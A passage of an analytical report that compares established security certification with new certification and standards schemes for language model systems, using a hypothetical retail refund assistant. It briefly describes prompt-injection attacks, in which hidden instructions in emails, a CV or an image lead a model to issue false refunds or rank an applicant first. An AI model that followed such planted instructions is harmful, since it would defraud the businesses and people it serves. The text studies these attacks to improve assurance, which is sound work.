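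Common Criteria lets vendors extend a certificate to a slightly changed product without a full evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates for products in which a vulnerability had been found since certification. One vendor apparently left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual so that users would keep it switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that had been public before the original certification. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the target of evaluation, but gave their reasons only in confidential documents.

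Operators can also leave the certified configuration by accident, for example by changing a setting to fix a fault and forgetting to change it back. Patel proposes that devices include a command to check whether they are still in the evaluated configuration. Some vendors already supply tools for this.

A written threat model helps in a similar way by stating which attacks the product should withstand, but it also lets a vendor exclude the difficult ones. The security target for one certified network camera treated the camera's network connection as trusted, and the certification report states that attackers have "no chance" of connecting a malicious device. A version of Windows got EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Buyers could read these assumptions, which makes certification more transparent than a letter grade, but this disclosure protects only those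 who read the documents and recognise that their own situation is different.

### Assessors whom the vendor pays

Under the US scheme that preceded Common Criteria, the National Security Agency evaluated products itself. Today the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory to do it. Murdoch and colleagues argue that vendors will prefer laboratories that ask fewer questions or finish sooner. Laboratories with high standards had complained to the researchers about losing business.

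Two safeguards are supposed to counter this pressure. A government body reviews each laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, and it can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. As of 2012, Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence for this reason. This could mean that the threat was enough to maintain standards or that nobody enforced them.

A British payment terminal shows what can happen without the government's review. The Ingenico i3300 was supposed to resist devices that record customers' PINs, but a criminal could defeat this protection by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. Patel describes the terminal as certified, but Murdoch and colleagues found that it never was. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it under a scheme run by a banking trade body,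 and no government body authorised to certify products had taken part. The researchers could not find out which laboratory evaluated the terminal, and were refused a copy of its report.

These cases show a conflict of interest, but not how many flaws laboratories miss because of it. Laboratories may have missed EUCLEAK in so many evaluations simply because it was hard to find. To test which explanation is right, a certification body could assign laboratories to products at random and compare their results with those of laboratories that vendors chose. Murdoch and colleagues suggest limiting the manufacturer's choice of laboratory where other people bear the losses. For payment terminals, those people include customers whom banks accuse of carelessness after a fraud.

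### Withdrawing a certificate

A certificate can mislead buyers if it stays valid after somebody discovers a serious flaw. Certification bodies can withdraw certificates, but there is little public evidence that they do so when vulnerabilities appear. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and only two were for products with a known vulnerability. They infer that most certificates that end early do so for other reasons, but they could not confirm this because the public records don't say why a certificate ended. They recommend that certification bodies publish the reason, partly because a vendor has little incentive to tell its customers about a flaw.

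An expiry date is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that a product is flawed. A firm loses its Cyber Essentials certificate after a year unless it applies again. This limits how long an outdated result can circulate, although a flaw that becomes public in the first month can still cause damage for the remaining eleven.

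## Certification schemes for language model systems compared with established practice

Buyers of language model systems can now ask for certificates and independent test reports too. Some schemes examine a company's procedures and others examine a finished application, but most set no numerical pass mark. China's national standard sets several, but they mainly limit what a model may write rather than how easily an attacker can take control of it.

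### Management systems, principles and performance tests

ISO/IEC 42001 resembles ISO/IEC 27001 but covers how an organisation manages AI. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that ISO/IEC 42001 targets the management system, not the behaviour of AI agents. The retailer's insurer could not learn from a certificate for either standard how often hidden instructions in emails succeed.

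The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) addresses security more directly in its standard EN 304 223. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, it has 13 principles covering five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. It covers threats such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and indirect prompt injection. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026) is not meant for academics whose systems will not be deployed. The principles describe what companies should do, but they set no maximum attack success rate, and a company that follows them does not automatically receive a certificate.

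Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 14 October 2026. One follows the procedure in the EU's AI Act to assess high-risk biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely. BSI does not yet have the EU designation it needs to issue formal certificates, so for now this scheme only helps companies prepare.

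BSI's second scheme tests finished language model applications, including their instructions, data sources and guardrails. Testing the whole deployment is the right approach, but the qualities Biometric Update lists are correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries, none of which measures resistance to attack. An assistant could answer every question about delivery times correctly and still be tricked into paying an attacker. BSI promises "defined, measurable criteria" in *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* but gives no minimum score there.

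The third scheme examines how a developer identifies and controls the risks of one AI product. It draws on a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and on the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. Developers who pass get a certificate, a technical report and the right to display a BSI mark. The mark certifies how the developer handles risks, but buyers could easily mistake it for a security test result.

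BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. This shows demand for certificates, but it also means a weak scheme could do harm, because buyers might trust an insecure product more after it passed.

Germany's federal cybersecurity office, also abbreviated BSI, has drafted A5, a separate set of audit criteria for AI. The security company usd reports that the office accepted comments until 31 August 2026.

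### AIUC-1 and its link to insurance

AIUC-1 fits the refund assistant better because it covers AI agents and includes prompt injection and unauthorised actions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to offer a standard, audits and liability insurance together, and that the company compares this with how car insurers developed crash tests.

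AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Auditors review a company's evidence once a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists requirements that third parties test for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, includes an example much like the retailer's. In it, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The company must show transaction limits, records of tool calls and settings that restrict the agent's tools. An independent tester then tries to make the agent act outside its authority or reach restricted data. The report records the acceptance criteria and findings,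 and the company using the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

AIUC does not appear to publish a maximum attack success rate for certified agents. Certification can involve more than 5,000 simulated attacks, but a buyer also needs to know how many succeeded and how many successes AIUC allows.

OWASP has published a crosswalk that matches AIUC-1's requirements with OWASP's ten main risks for AI agents. These risks overlap with AIVSS categories such as tool misuse and cascading failures. The crosswalk identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity and the containment of running agents. It helps vendors find missing controls, but a vendor with a control for every form of tool misuse could still have a flaw that scores 9.9 on AIVSS. The crosswalk doesn't set a pass mark based on these severity scores.

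The insurance link creates a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

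That reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. If it pays claims itself, lax testing would cost it money. If another insurer paid them and AIUC earned only a commission, it would have less reason to be strict, because lax testing could bring in more customers. Researchers could use claims data to measure how well the tests work by comparing certified agents with uncertified ones doing similar jobs.

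Vendors also have a lot of control over what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audit covered the agent, tools and model version they will use.

### The EU's cybersecurity requirement

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change the systems' behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. The retailer's assistant would not normally count as high-risk, but a system that screens job applications would. An applicant could attack it by hiding a paragraph in their CV that tells the model to rank them first.

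The EU postponed this requirement in July, when it amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation cites delays in preparing standards and in setting up national systems for conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

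The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a product complying with it meets the matching legal requirements unless someone proves otherwise. Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption. The Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a separate standard.

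The formal vote on that quality management standard, EN 18286, ended in June 2026. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is further behind. A standards catalogue lists the draft as not harmonised and gives 7 May as the start of consultation. Serbia's standards institute lists 6 July as the closing date. No later stage appears to be public as of early December.

The May 2026 draft of prEN 18282 defines direct and indirect prompt injection and has clauses on when to test during a system's life, what to assume about an attacker's knowledge, and when to accept a result. The acceptance clause is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain detailed thresholds for different systems. The draft also accepts that nobody can remove every risk. When a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in writing. This flexibility makes sense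 while defences are immature, but two compliant systems could have very different attack success rates.

### China's written thresholds

China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the 2024 document as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The translation shows that the document already covered training data, models and safety measures, and included assessment requirements.

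The new standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), specifies how many questions to write, how many to sample and what result to expect.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of listed risks |
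| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Harmful content in training data | – | 4,000 items checked by people and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% clean by people's checks, 98% by software's |

The 90% mark is in the standard's main requirements, while the refusal marks are in an appendix of reference methods. Separate marks for the two kinds of refusal are a strength, because a model can't pass by refusing everything. Assessors must update the question banks at least once a month. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so large providers can probably meet its pass marks.

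The standard fixes the size of a question bank but not its difficulty, so one provider's 92% may be a worse result than another's 90%. The 90% mark also covers 31 kinds of risk together, so a model can reach it while failing every question about one of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions with 50 about promoting terrorism or extremism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed only those 25 would score 97.5%. The refusal test might not reveal this weakness either. If 20 of its 500 questions concerned terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would score 96%.

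"Security" in this standard largely means acceptable content. The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean safety or security, and CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate abuse. Its 31 risks include subverting state power, pornography, discrimination, breaches of business ethics and inaccurate information. Some overlap with this field's sense of security. If the retailer's assistant revealed another customer's address, the answer would count as a failure because it infringes that customer's privacy, but a message confirming a false refund would probably pass.

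China's standard requires providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks. Assessors check this by reviewing logs and documents that describe the monitoring and detection methods. They do not have to attack the system or measure how often attacks succeed. The standard shows that regulators can set numerical thresholds, but it sets none for prompt injection.

### Comparison with Common Criteria and ISO/IEC 27001

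The first table compares what the schemes examine. BSI's biometric service follows the AI Act, so it has no separate row.

| Scheme | Target | Threat model | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | One product version in one configuration | Usually stated in the security target | Meets the vendor's claims and resists a stated strength of attacker |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's handling of security risks | The organisation decides | No number |
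| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's handling of AI | The organisation decides | No number |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI systems throughout their life | Includes poisoning and indirect injection | No maximum attack success rate |
| BSI performance test | A finished language model application | None | No published minimum |
| BSI risk management assessment | Risk controls for one AI product | Depends on the product | No published minimum |
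| AIUC-1 | An agent the vendor selects | Includes injection and unauthorised actions | No published maximum attack success rate |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | High-risk AI systems | Outsiders exploiting AI vulnerabilities | An appropriate level; standard unfinished |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Generative AI services for the public | Mainly harmful content | 90%, 95% and 5%, as above |

The second covers who does the checking and what happens afterwards. "Unclear" means that the scheme's public descriptions give no rule.

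| Scheme | Assessor | After an update | Withdrawal | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Accredited laboratory paid by the vendor; certification body reviews its work | Vendor must certify the new version or extend the certificate | Possible; reasons seldom public | Security target and summary report |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Accredited certification body paid by the organisation | Certificate normally continues | Possible | Certificate, but not the audit report |
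| ETSI EN 304 223 | Depends on who applies it | Maintenance is one of the five phases | No certificate | The standard itself |
| BSI performance test | BSI | Results describe the old version | No certificate | Whatever the customer shares |
| BSI risk management assessment | BSI | Unclear | Unclear | BSI mark |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC runs tests; auditors it accredits review evidence | Tests repeat every quarter | Unclear | Mark in a public registry |
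| EU AI Act | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system | Major changes can require a new assessment | Outside bodies can withdraw certificates | Limited; authorities can see the technical file |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | The provider; outside evaluators can use the same methods | Provider reassesses after important updates | No certificate | No duty to publish test scores |

The Cloud Security Alliance owns the registry that displays AIUC-1's mark. None of the new schemes appears to publish a per-product document comparable to Common Criteria's security target.

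### Why language models are hard to certify

A Common Criteria certificate can name the exact version a laboratory tested. A retailer that rents a model over the internet may not know which version it is using, because the provider can change the model without changing its name. If the provider offers fixed versions, a certificate can name one, but it is useful only until the provider retires that version. Otherwise, the retailer needs a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes. The retailer can also send the model the same test prompts every day and look for differences, although a small set of prompts would probably miss a rare new failure.

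Besides the provider's updates, AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment, including new instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, transaction limits and kinds of attack. The retailer controls most of these, so it can test a higher refund cap before introducing it, but it can't test a model update beforehand if it only learns about the update afterwards.

Variation between runs also makes language models difficult to certify. Evaluators usually expect a repeated test on conventional software to give the same result, but a language model may resist an attack 49 times and follow it on the fiftieth. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time, and a product fails certification if the attack works even once. If two equally competent laboratories each try it 50 times, each has a 64% chance of seeing it succeed, and there is a 46% chance that they reach different verdicts. A fair rule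 would have to specify the number of attempts and the highest acceptable success rate.

Setting an acceptable rate of successful prompt injections is difficult because the attack does not depend on a mistake in the code. When evaluators find a conventional flaw, the vendor can usually fix it before getting the certificate, but no patch reliably stops a model from following an attacker's instructions in an email. If a single successful injection meant failure, probably no current model would pass. If certifiers allow some successes, they also have to specify how skilled the attacker is and how much harm a success can do.

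For some harms, a certifier can avoid the problem by certifying a limit enforced outside the model. The retailer's release program, which pays only after the warehouse logs a return, is conventional software. It gives the same output for the same input, and the retailer decides when to change it. A laboratory could evaluate it much as it would a firewall. But this approach doesn't cover harm caused by the model's text, such as a leaked address.

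### The refund assistant after a model update

Suppose the retailer gets its assistant assessed in January, and the provider replaces the model in March without notice. Hidden instructions made the old model request a false refund in 1% of attempts, but they succeed in 4% of attempts on the new one.

The retailer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would remain valid. At the next audit, the auditor might ask how the retailer manages changes by suppliers, but would not have to measure the new attack success rate. The new model might do better than the old one on BSI's performance test if its answers were more accurate. Under China's standard, the service provider would have to repeat its assessment if the update was important, a term the standard does not define. Even then, the content tests could easily miss the refund attack. A Common Criteria certificate would cover only the old version.

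AIUC-1's quarterly tests would be the most likely to detect the change. But if the update came the day after a test, the new model could run for almost three months before the next test. At a million requests a month, it would handle nearly three million in that time.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the deployment. With 200 attacks a month, a $50 cap and no release program, the retailer's expected loss would rise from $100 to $400 a month. With the release program, the extra refund requests would fail unless the goods had come back, so the retailer would lose nothing to this attack.

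AIUC recommends retesting only the affected parts if a company can show that the rest has not changed. Because the model has changed, the retailer should repeat its tests for leaked addresses and hidden instructions, but it would not need another evaluation of its release program. It may also need new tests. If the new model can read images, an attacker could put instructions in a photograph of a damaged coat, an attack the January assessment would not have covered.

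According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in use before the EU's new rules apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a recruitment assistant would therefore have a reason to describe a new model as a minor change. A rule based on test results would be harder to exploit. For example, an update could count as significant if it raised the attack success rate above an agreed limit.

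### Does continuous testing weaken a certificate?

The case for continuous testing is that both the system and the attacks keep changing. A model that passed in January may have been replaced by March, and even if it hasn't, attackers may have found a new method. Annual certification would therefore rely on old evidence for most of the year. Frequent tests also show whether security is improving, which a single test cannot do.

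A certificate should contain a definite claim that other people can check. If the model, the attacks and the criteria all change between tests, two passing results may not be comparable. A falling attack success rate could mean that the agent became more secure, or that the tester ran out of ideas for new attacks. A vendor that sees the test results every quarter can also train its agent to resist the particular attacks used in the tests.

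Repeated testing can also make certification easier to pass. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of passing each time because its answers vary. If the certifier counts any pass, the agent has a 76% chance of succeeding within four independent attempts. The certifier should therefore disclose failed attempts and decide in advance what happens after a failure. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1's certificate reflects only the annual audit and tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, which could reveal a more recent failure.

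These objections are mostly about how certifiers report results. A certifier can keep one set of attacks fixed and secret so that results remain comparable, and add a second set that follows new methods. AIUC suggests that each assessment record should name the configuration, the version of the criteria and the date of testing, and show whether the system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. The March update would then change the assistant's status to "due for reassessment" as soon as the retailer discovered the update. Continuous testing without such a record is useful to the vendor but gives outsiders little reason to rely on the certificate.

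### Who is qualified to assess these systems

Certifying a language model system depends on assessors who know how to attack a language model. Reviewing access policies or audit logs takes different skills, so accreditation for one job is little evidence of competence in the other. BSI promotes its language model test partly by mentioning that three accreditation bodies recognise BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. That recognition covers audits of management systems, so it is not evidence that BSI can find a new prompt injection.

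In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK and valued the market at about £1 billion in 2024. Independent assessors made up a relatively small part of that market and faced numerous barriers, although many AI companies lacked the skills to do the work themselves. The department expected the market to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI came down. Growth on that scale would require many more skilled assessors, and the number of companies does not show how good their work is.

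The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, and the present government does not appear to have said publicly whether it will continue the plan.

A government or accreditation body could test the assessors directly by building a copy of the refund assistant, planting several known weaknesses in it, and asking each company to assess it without telling them what to look for. The results would show which weaknesses each company found and whether different companies reached the same verdict on the same system.
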